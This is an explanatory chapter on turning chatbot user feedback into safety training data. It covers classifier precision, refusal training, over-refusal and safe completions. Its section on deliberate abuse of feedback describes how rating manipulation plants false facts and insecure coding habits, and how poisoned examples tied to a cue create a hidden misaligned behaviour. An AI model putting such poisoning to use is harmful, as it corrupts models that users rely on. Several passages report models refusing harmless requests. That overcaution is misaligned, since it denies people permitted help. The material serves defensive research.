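Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when the failure is rare. Suppose that a chatbot's traffic contains 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are true cases of some serious failure. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other messages. It then produces 900 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. In general,

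$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

where $p$ is the share of messages with the failure, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. With $p = 0.0001$, $R = 0.9$ and $F = 0.001$, precision is 8.3%. At three minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 545 hours to get through them all, and would find a real failure about once every 36 minutes.

If the next version of the chatbot halves the number of failures, the same classifier will produce 450 true flags and still about 10,000 false ones, so precision will drop to 4.3%. Skipping triage therefore becomes riskier as models improve. The failure rate also helps explain why BlenderBot's users flagged replies fairly accurately. About one reply in six was bad, so even a careless thumbs-down had a reasonable chance of marking a real failure.

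Lowering the false-alarm rate is the most effective remedy. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to 47%. A second check can also remove many false flags. At the 0.1% rate, an LLM judge that confirmed 90% of the true flags and rejected 95% of the false ones would pass on 810 true flags and 500 false ones, which would raise precision to 62% but lose 90 real failures. This calculation assumes that the judge and the classifier make different mistakes. If both misclassify the same slang or medical terms, the judge will confirm many of the false alarms.

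### Finding the cause of a thumbs-down at NVIDIA

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that answers questions from more than 30,000 employees. In the three months after its release, the assistant received 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. At the reported volume of around 2,000 queries a week, employees gave a thumbs-down to roughly one query in fifty.

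The assistant uses a router to pick one of seven specialised components, another step to rephrase the question for a document search, and a model to write an answer from the documents found. When an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, the router picked the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, and the assistant replied that it didn't have enough information. When another employee asked about the "RESS planning team", the assistant interpreted this as "Resource Planning", but RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services.

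The engineers traced 26 of the 495 thumbs down to routing errors. They estimated that about 16 more were rephrasing errors, based on a manual review of 250 reports, although the 10 they found in that review would scale up to about 20. They grouped the remaining 453 as "other errors".

The engineers fixed the vacation question by retraining the router rather than writing a better final reply. The model had not received the policy document, so training it on a corrected answer would have taught it to state facts that its sources didn't contain.

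Shukla and colleagues also used an LLM judge to look for routing errors. It flagged 140, but people who knew the company found that only 32 were real, a precision of 23%. Shukla and colleagues say the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms. Without the human check, the engineers would have trained the router on 108 wrong corrections.

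Manual review was too slow to continue on a larger scale, and it produced very little data for rephrasing. The researchers chose four of the 10 errors, and a large model generated 5,000 similar examples from them. Fine-tuning a smaller, faster model on these examples raised rephrasing accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%. But the test examples came from the same 5,000, so the gain may not extend to errors unlike those four.

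### Complaints in the user's next message

Many users who never press a feedback button still object in their next message, either by saying the answer is wrong or by rephrasing the question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such complaints in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages at later turns contained feedback, most of it negative.

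These complaints are harder to detect than a thumbs-down. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, searched whole conversations for feedback, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. Newer models probably do better, but people also sometimes disagree about what counts as feedback. Two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Users' reactions were also a poor guide to refusals and safety failures. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so collecting complaints will not turn up an unusual number of over-refusals. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Reviewing only negative feedback would miss those replies, and training on praised replies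 would reinforce them.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether user complaints can be used to find useful training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies for 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and for 20,000 random ones, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on each set. On WildBench, a test built from difficult requests by real users, the models trained on random conversations had slightly better average scores in all four comparisons, though some differences were tiny. Results were mixed on a shorter and easier test. When the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint before it wrote the new reply, WildBench scores fell, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

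Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than others have claimed. They had models revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong LLM judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

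Another LLM judge had decided which revisions solved the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (kappa 0.24). The evidence is more reliable for errors the researchers had planted (kappa 0.81). On the planted errors, a detailed complaint raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, but the pairwise judge still picked the right revision only 55% of the time. Just saying that something was wrong raised success by 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one, so a thumbs-down without a reason has some value.

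Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model judged revisions less accurately when it had been unable to fix the original reply without help. Developers who use an LLM judge to confirm flags may therefore reject the complaints that contain the most new information. People should read at least a sample of the flags that the judge rejects.

Some valid complaints make bad training data because they apply only to the user who made them. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. The first reply did not meet that user's needs, but a model trained on the correction might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86% of them. Complaints specific to one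 user belong in that user's personal settings, if anywhere.

### Deliberate abuse of feedback

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can affect the next model for all users, which gives some people a reason to vote dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user with no special access could use ratings to plant false claims and insecure coding habits in a model trained on that feedback. The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the total, and most of the effect remained even with a hundred times as many ordinary ratings in the training data. A popular chatbot can therefore be vulnerable even when honest voters far outnumber dishonest ones.

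The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two given answers. False facts rarely appeared in open-ended replies, reaching only 16% of them even when half of the training data was hostile. The insecure coding habit, however, did carry over to open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues trained open models of about 7 billion parameters directly on the ratings, while commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

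Someone abusing the feedback system has less control when flagged replies are replaced than when the model is trained directly on ratings, because somebody else writes the new text. But if many people falsely report accurate answers on a disputed subject as harmful, and reviewers choose a refusal when in doubt, the next model will still refuse more questions on that subject.

Filtering by user works less well as a defence when one person spreads the votes over many accounts. A developer can also cap how many flags from one account, or on one narrow subject, enter a training batch. These caps would limit the absolute number of hostile votes, but they would also discard honest reports when a real fault suddenly affects many people. General ability tests can't replace these measures, because the manipulated models in Hillel and colleagues' experiments scored about as well as before on a broad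 knowledge test.

Careful review of each example may not be enough either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own could create a hidden behaviour when mixed with similar clean examples. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned data gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time when the prompt contained a certain cue, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. After training on a mixture of poisoned and clean data, the rate was 15.7% with the cue and close to normal without it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the cue because the clean examples provide a contrast.

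The harmless conversations that developers mix in to prevent over-refusal could supply the contrast a model needs to learn a hidden behaviour from a poisoned batch. The evidence so far comes mainly from two small language models and purpose-built data, and nobody has shown the effect with ordinary user flags. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that reveal an example's source, such as a template used by only one source, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Developers can also test the model after training on the full mixture, but this will reveal a hidden behaviour only if some test prompts contain the cue or something close to it.

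## Experiments on training refusals back into the model

Replacing bad replies with refusals should make the next model refuse similar requests, but it may also make the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers have measured both effects by training copies of one model on different replacement replies. Most of the models were far smaller than current commercial chatbots, so the exact percentages will not carry over, but the reasons some replacements work better than others are more likely to apply.

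### The baked-in recipe

A common way to stop a chatbot from giving offensive replies was to run a separate classifier alongside it. The classifier checked each message and reply, and a stock sentence replaced anything it flagged as unsafe. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to build this behaviour into the chatbot itself, partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier. They called this "baked-in" safety.

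The researchers started from conversations between people, mostly from Reddit. A classifier checked the last message and the reply in each. If it flagged either as unsafe, the researchers kept the message, replaced the reply with a canned one and trained on the new pair as usual. They tried two canned replies. One was a bland apology for not knowing what to say, and the other changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087.

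Deleting unsafe conversations is simpler, but a model that has never seen an insult may copy the first one it encounters. In a comparison of small models, the classifier flagged 15.9% of replies to Reddit messages with no intervention, 5.8% after the researchers deleted unsafe conversations, and 0.05% after they baked in canned replies. But the baked-in model changed the subject so often that its replies had only half as many words in common with human ones. Further training on ordinary conversations fixed this but erased most of the safety gain, raising the flagged share to 13.2%. When the researchers included canned replies in this later training too, the share fell to 0.2% and the chatbot still conversed normally. Developers who add refusals at one stage of training therefore need to check that the model still refuses after the next.

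Human judges found a smaller improvement. Three people rated each reply to 180 conversations designed to provoke the chatbot. The original 2.7-billion-parameter model gave acceptable replies 55.0% of the time. Versions trained to change the subject did so 75.6% or 78.3% of the time, depending on which classifier had selected the unsafe examples. When the classifier behind the 75.6% result ran alongside the original chatbot, the rate was 87.2%, so the trained model had learned only part of what the classifier could detect. Users found the subject-changing models about as engaging as the original, but they preferred the original to the apologising model by 60% to 40%.

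Xu and colleagues also varied how often the apologising model saw canned replies in training. It apologised in response to 17.1% of Reddit messages at the lowest setting and 83.4% at the highest. Their filter had found unsafe content in only about 30% of Reddit conversations, so the model was probably apologising to many people who had written nothing wrong. It never apologised more than 2.3% of the time on politer conversations written by crowdworkers, so testing on those alone would have revealed almost none of the over-refusal.

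### Learning from bad replies with the Cringe loss

In 2023, Xu and colleagues applied the recipe to unsafe replies from BlenderBot 3's public deployment. A model can't learn directly from bad replies through supervised fine-tuning, so they also used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022).

A bad reply contains no hint of what the model should have written instead, so the method takes alternatives from the model itself. At each token of the bad reply, the training program looks at the few tokens that the model currently ranks highest, leaves out the bad one, and draws one of the others at random, favouring the more probable. It then compares the two:

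$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\big)$$

Here $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token, before it converts scores into probabilities, and $s^+$ is its score for the alternative. If the bad token scores 5 and the alternative 4, the loss is about 1.31. If training lowers the bad token's score to 1, the loss drops to about 0.05. This loss uses the same function as the loss for preference pairs, but it compares single tokens, and no person or reward model has approved the alternative. Developers add the Cringe loss, multiplied by a weight they choose, to the ordinary supervised loss on good replies.

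An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the bad token's probability without favouring any particular replacement. The Cringe loss favours tokens that already have a high probability under the model, which should help keep its sentences fluent. But if the bad token is an insult, another likely token may also be an insult, so the replacement isn't necessarily safe.

Adolphs and colleagues got their best results by repeating the process. The trained model wrote new replies to the same conversations, a classifier sorted them into good and bad, and the researchers trained the model on those replies as well. A later paper, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), extended the loss to preference pairs.

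### Seven versions of BlenderBot 3

Xu and colleagues compared the original 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 model with six retrained versions. They tested each model on real conversations at four levels, from safe to highly adversarial. In conversations at the hardest level, the old safety classifier had flagged at least 5% of the messages, and the reward model had judged BlenderBot's original reply bad.

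In the table, "quality" is the share of replies that the reward model rated good. "Overlap" measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many words the replies shared with ones written by members of the research lab.

| Version | Quality | Overlap | Safe replies, safe conversations | Safe replies, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| B. Trained on replies that the reward model sorted into good and bad | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
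| C. B, with unsafe replies penalised | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| D. B, with one fixed canned reply | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| E. B, with varied canned replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| F. E, with canned replies penalised in safe conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| G. F, with unsafe replies penalised | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

Version B learned from general feedback, with the Cringe loss applied to the bad replies. Its quality rose, but it became slightly less safe in the hardest conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's ratings reflected many things besides safety, and that some replies it rated as good were unsafe. A developer therefore can't rely on general preference training to fix a safety problem.

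Version C, which penalised unsafe replies, recovered only five points of safety at the hardest level. Its quality fell by 19 points, and it often produced incoherent text. Xu and colleagues think the model had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, since the Cringe loss only steers it away from particular words.

Version D did give the model a set reply, "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" Safety at the hardest level jumped to 99.4%, but the model also gave this reply in harmless conversations. Because so many training examples had the same target, the model could reduce its loss by making that reply more probable everywhere, and it had little need to learn which conversations called for it.

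For version E, a program picked out a name or subject from the user's last message and inserted it into one of several templates. The model now had to use the message to predict the canned reply, and quality recovered to 87.7%. The overlap score recovered less, to 15.59, still below the original model's. Xu and colleagues found that the model still changed the subject too often. The reward model may have scored the varied replies higher than the experts would have.

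Version F solved this with contrast examples, safe conversations in which the model was penalised for giving a canned reply. Because a canned reply was right in some conversations and wrong in others, the model had to rely on the content of the conversation to decide when to give one. Quality returned to 90.4%, and safety at the hardest level was 99.6%. Version G restored the penalty on unsafe replies, which made little difference. The penalty no longer damaged the model's replies, probably because the model had by then learned what to say instead.

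A more recent experiment with preference pairs also shows why a model needs to learn to write the refusal. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe trying to train a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, they paired each harmful reply from the model with a good refusal and trained on the pairs with DPO. By the end, the model favoured the refusal in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Supervised training on refusals did work. DPO can make a refusal much more likely relative to the harmful reply while the model still starts its own replies by complying.

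That failure may not occur in other models. Menezes and colleagues had few pairs and a model that strongly tended to comply, whereas Meta has used DPO for urgent safety fixes in its social chatbots. The practical lesson is to test the responses a model generates on its own before trusting its training metrics.

### How far to trust the 99.6%

In the BlenderBot comparison, the same classifier chose which replies to replace and then scored the safety of the chatbot's replies, so it would have missed the same kinds of failure both times. No person rated the replies. Canned replies always count as safe, so a chatbot that gave only canned replies would score 100%.

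Xu and colleagues had warned in 2020 of a similar problem, that a chatbot with a live safety classifier would look perfect if the same classifier graded it. They recommended human judges for such systems. In their own human evaluation that year, about a quarter of the baked-in models' replies to provocative conversations were still unacceptable. The two tests used different conversations, so that figure can't be used to correct the 99.6%, but it is a reason to doubt that the real failure rate was below one in 200.

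The quality score has the same weakness, because the reward model that produced it had also labelled the training data. The overlap with expert replies is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on either model. It also shows that a canned reply does serious damage and that contrast examples repair most of it. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than the safety percentages.

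Results from the full 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x model don't settle the matter. Xu and colleagues trained it on good and bad replies in much the same way as version B, and they don't mention using canned replies. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the original, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. These ratings came from safe conversations, so they are weak evidence of how the model would handle hostile users.

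### Why the opening words matter

Current models write more varied refusals than BlenderBot did, but many still begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether this sentence causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals. They kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the form of the refusals.

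The next table gives Kim and Kim's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell has two figures because they used two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal sentence, then an explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
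| "Thank you for asking!", then an explanation | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then an explanation | 55%, 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

Varying the refusal sentence helped, as it had with BlenderBot, but removing it helped more. A model trained only on explanations still declined to help blow up a house, calling it illegal and dangerous. The polite phrase in the second row contains no refusal, yet it did nearly as much damage as the stock sentence. This suggests that repetition itself is harmful. When all refusals begin the same way, the model can learn to connect that opening with alarming words in the request and respond less to what the user wants.

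In another test that supports this, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen word, and left the others as explanations. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", such as ones about taking photographs. Models trained with the sentence attached to a different word answered 88% to 90% of them. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer harmless money questions whichever word the researchers had chosen.

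Dropping the stock refusal sentence can make a model slightly less safe. In another model, Mistral-7B, explanations that named the requested act raised the share of harmful requests answered from at most 1% on both tests to 6% on one and 8% on the other. Replies to jailbreaks (requests disguised to get around safety training) were about as safe with explanations alone as with the refusal sentence added. A language model graded the replies in these tests, but its judgements of the harmless requests agreed well with people's.

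The easiest way for a developer to improve replacement responses is to explain in each refusal what is wrong with that particular request. In Dana's case, "Hiding this from him would mean tracking him without his knowledge" would teach the model more than "I can't help with that."

### How many refusals to mix in

A few hundred refusals can make a model less harmful. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general training examples. People hired to provoke a chatbot wrote the harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the new replies, most of which were refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set) reduced it substantially. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

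When trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training set, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The general ability tests did not detect the problem.

The phrasing of the requests also mattered. Models that had learned to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to comply when the same request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. Training on both questions and instructions worked better. Training data made from flagged conversations will reflect the phrasings in those conversations, so a developer may need to add reworded versions of the requests.

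It would be convenient if there were a fixed limit of around 5% for refusals, but later experiments contradict this. Menezes and colleagues kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests in every training set, and changed only the amount of general data. These are some of the results, converted into counts:

| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
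|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

When refusals made up 42% of the mix, the model wrongly refused only two of 34 harmless requests. The apparent rise at 60% general data was only two more requests, and it may be chance because the researchers trained just one model at each setting. The fall from 11 wrong refusals to two or three is more convincing. The model had already trained on 291,223 general examples before this fine-tuning, which may be why so many refusals in the mix caused so few wrong ones. The percentage of refusals in a mix is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model learned beforehand.

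Earlier in the same project, raising the number of general examples from 200 to 1,700 had cut wrong refusals from 50.0% to 23.5%. The model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. The researchers then added more examples of good answers to people in crisis, and wrong refusals fell to 11.8%. In larger tests, the final model refused 97.2% of harmful requests and 9.2% of harmless ones.

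These crisis examples served the same purpose as BlenderBot's safe conversations, in which canned replies were penalised. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found that many such examples are needed. Among the mixtures tested, the best balance came from 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at reducing over-refusal. Kim and Kim's results are further evidence against a universal ratio. Refusals made up 20% of every mixture they tried, yet the share of harmless requests answered ranged from about 40% to 80%.

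Adding poor safety examples can be worse than adding none. *DataRx* (2026) reports experiments that trained chatbots on other tasks, such as mathematics or translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. Without safety examples, Llama3-8B gave unsafe replies to 20.2% of harmful requests on average. Random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, lowered this to 7.5%, while random examples from a noisier dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%. Two other models also became safer with Aegis and less safe with BeaverTails.

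*DataRx* selects harmful requests for which the model's own reply differs most from a proper refusal, as measured by the model's internal activity. With this selection, even BeaverTails made Llama3-8B safer, with 13.7% of its replies unsafe. Developers with more repaired conversations than they need could similarly run the current model on each one and keep those where it still fails. Examples the model already handles well mostly add to the number of refusals.

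### Conflicting labels at Shopify

When developers add new refusals to old training data, the old data may contain a full answer to the same request. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, had this problem with its assistant, Sidekick. One part of Sidekick turns a merchant's description of a group of customers into a query in Shopify's own search language. Engineers had fine-tuned an open model for this task on tens of thousands of queries from production traffic, which had all passed evaluation and included no refusals.

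The model therefore tried to answer impossible requests. Shopify doesn't store customers' occupations, but if a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model wrote a query that found nobody, and the merchant could conclude that no doctors shopped there. The right reply was that the search was impossible.

Shopify worked with the data-labelling company Toloka to produce about 600 ordinary queries and 602 refusal annotations. The engineers first merged these with the production data and retrained the model, but it improved only a little. The same request could appear with a working query in the production data and a refusal in the new data, and adding more refusals would not have resolved this contradiction.

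The engineers then had four large language models judge the whole training set, using examples from Toloka's data as a guide. The judges sorted problem requests into four categories that did not overlap:

- The request can be met once another part of Sidekick supplies more information.
- It needs a feature that Shopify doesn't have.
- It belongs to a different tool, such as sales analytics.
- It is ambiguous, and the merchant needs to clarify it.

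The system changed a label only if all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons, and it dropped examples on which they disagreed. Training on the cleaned data gave a pass rate of 0.798 on Shopify's evaluation, compared with 0.762 for training the same starting model on the simple merge. Shopify also reports a rise from 0.619 to 0.798 over the model then in production, but that model had not been trained on any refusals, so the 0.036 difference between the cleaned data and the simple merge is the better estimate of what the judges contributed.

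Each of the four judges matched the human labels about 90% of the time. If their errors were independent and each chose between two verdicts, all four would be right on about 66% of requests and all wrong on 0.01%. Keeping only the requests they agreed on would then remove nearly every error, along with about a third of the data. But these judges had learned from the same examples and probably shared some mistakes, so more errors would remain. The discarded requests would also be mostly hard ones, which the model most needs to learn. Shopify's engineers write that people should decide such cases.

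In a manual check, the new model's refusal accuracy was 86.3% and its false positive rate was 4.6%. Most requests are presumably possible, so even a low false positive rate could produce many wrong refusals. If these figures mean that the model refuses 86.3% of impossible requests and 4.6% of possible ones, and 50 of every 1,000 requests are impossible, it would correctly refuse about 43 requests and wrongly refuse about 44.

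Shopify's refusals concern what the software can do, not what would be harmful. Engineers can check whether a database stores occupations, and a merchant gains nothing by disguising the request. Whether Dana may turn on location sharing depends on a written policy and her intent, so four judges would probably disagree more often about her conversation. The same conflict between labels can still arise if the older training data contains a full answer to someone who asked how to turn on location sharing on a partner's phone. A developer who adds Dana's refusal then has to find that example and decide whether to keep it.

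## Experiments on safe completions in place of refusals

A reviewer who can write only refusals or full answers mainly has to decide whether the chatbot should have fulfilled the request in a flagged conversation. With safe completions, the reviewer decides how much of an answer the policy allows. The replacement response should be the most helpful reply within that limit, so the reviewer has to judge what each part would enable someone to do.

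OpenAI adopted safe completions in place of refusals in 2025, in the safety training for GPT-5. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused if a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the newer policy, a model should avoid replies that would meaningfully help someone do harm, for example by giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas for harmful acts.

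Yuan and colleagues use a question about fireworks to show the problem with refusal training. A user asked for the specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The message read like an engineering exercise, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, answered in full with a list of parts. When the same question began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused in one sentence. Anyone it refused could have got the figures by rewording the question.

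GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request was worded innocently. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A reviewer correcting o3's full answer could write a similar reply without deciding whether the user was planning a display or a bomb, which is unclear from the message.

### Supervised examples with the policy removed

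OpenAI's supervised stage builds on deliberative alignment, its earlier method for teaching models to reason about a written policy before they answer. Engineers take a safety-related prompt and add the policy for its category, such as privacy, and an instruction to consult that policy. A reasoning model then writes out its intermediate steps and a reply, and a judge model filters out unsafe replies.

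The engineers store the original prompt, without the policy, as the input, and the reasoning and reply as the target. The model in training therefore has to learn to recall and apply a policy it can't see. For refusal training, the added instruction tells the model to choose between complying and refusing. For safe completions, the instruction also lets it give a restricted answer.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a user asks about paying for gum while walking out of a shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The reasoning classifies this as a request for help with theft and outlines a reply that mentions the consequences. The final reply is a refusal that suggests saving up for the earbuds.

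A developer who corrects flagged conversations for a reasoning model has to supply this reasoning too. If a reviewer rewrites only the final reply, the old reasoning may still support the original bad reply.

### One request under two reward schemes

The reward in the reinforcement-learning stage is helpfulness multiplied by safety, $r = h \cdot s$, the same score used to rank the replies to Dana. The scoring models take the prompt and the final reply as input, but not the reasoning.

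The next table uses invented scores to apply this reward to the fireworks question. It also shows a simplified version of refusal training, in which a reply earns 1 for complying with a request labelled harmless or refusing one labelled harmful, and 0 otherwise.

| Reply | Refusal training, "harmless" label | Refusal training, "harmful" label | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the figures | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
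| "I can't help with that." | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Declines to give figures, offers standards and a blank template | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Explains the circuit and gives one figure | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

Refusal training rewards the model for answering requests labelled harmless and refusing the others. If labellers call 60% of such requests harmless, giving all the figures gets an average reward of 0.6 and refusing gets 0.4, so the model learns to give the figures to everyone. If they call only 40% harmless, it learns to refuse everyone. A bare refusal also gets the same reward as one that offers useful alternatives, so the model has no incentive to offer them.

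The safe-completion reward does not require such a label, and it is highest for the reply with the blank template. Multiplying the scores matters because if OpenAI added them instead, the dangerous answer would receive a reward of 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

Multiplying the scores gives less protection against small leaks. A reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 beats the blank template's 0.7 whenever its safety score is above about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). If the safety model gives 0.8 to a reply that reveals one minor but useful detail, training will favour that reply over the template.

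### OpenAI's comparisons with refusal training

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, but one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence of the method's effect.

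The test used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model wrote four replies to every prompt. A reasoning model graded each reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. It also labelled the intent of each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear).

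| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is partly a result of the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3, so a model that adds either to its refusals will score higher. The safety gain on dual-use prompts is more informative, because judging the request works worst on those prompts. In the controlled pair, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

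Another model-based grader, which did not have the policy, rated the severity of harm in each reply as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The safe-completion models' unsafe replies were less severe in both comparisons and for all three kinds of intent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

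The share of unsafe replies that are severe can fall even when the model is no safer. If a model gives 40 severely unsafe replies and 60 mildly unsafe ones, and retraining adds another 60 mild ones, the severe share drops from 40% to 25%. Yuan and colleagues also measured severity across all replies, including safe ones, and found the same shift towards milder harm.

Human reviewers graded replies to a separate sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them compared each pair of replies, without knowing which model had written which and without referring to OpenAI's policy.

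| Human judgement | Controlled: refusals | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completions, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together. Their judgments are better evidence than the automatic grades because they were not applying the policy the models were trained on. But "safe" in the table includes replies rated "borderline safe", and a general reviewer may not recognise a technical detail that would help an expert do harm.

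### The case for plain refusals

A plain refusal takes little skill to write, and a second reader can check it in seconds, but an annotator who writes or checks a safe completion has to know the subject well enough to tell background information from usable instructions.

People find it difficult to judge how harmful a reply to a dual-use request is. In *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), four students rated the harm of model replies to 120 prompts on a scale from 0 to 3. One student's rating typically differed from the average of the other three by about 0.27 for benign and malicious requests, but by 0.56 for dual-use ones. Annotators who write safe completions would probably disagree in the same way about how much to say, so the model would learn from inconsistent examples.

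A partial answer can also leak useful detail. Uppaal and colleagues wrote 115 tasks in benign, dual-use and malicious versions and tested 20 models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies. Outright refusals of the dual-use requests were rare, and the other replies fell into these groups:

| Reply to a dual-use request | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
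| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Vagueness probably didn't cause this, since models may give high-level answers mostly to riskier requests. But leaving out the steps clearly did not make the replies safe. For example, a general account of how a fraud works can still reveal which weakness to exploit.

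Given this finding, writers of replacement responses should look for a safer, nearby task that they can answer concretely, instead of making the original answer vaguer. For Dana, the vaguer answer would be a high-level overview of how people hide location sharing from a partner. The nearby task would be setting up sharing together, which the chatbot can explain in full.

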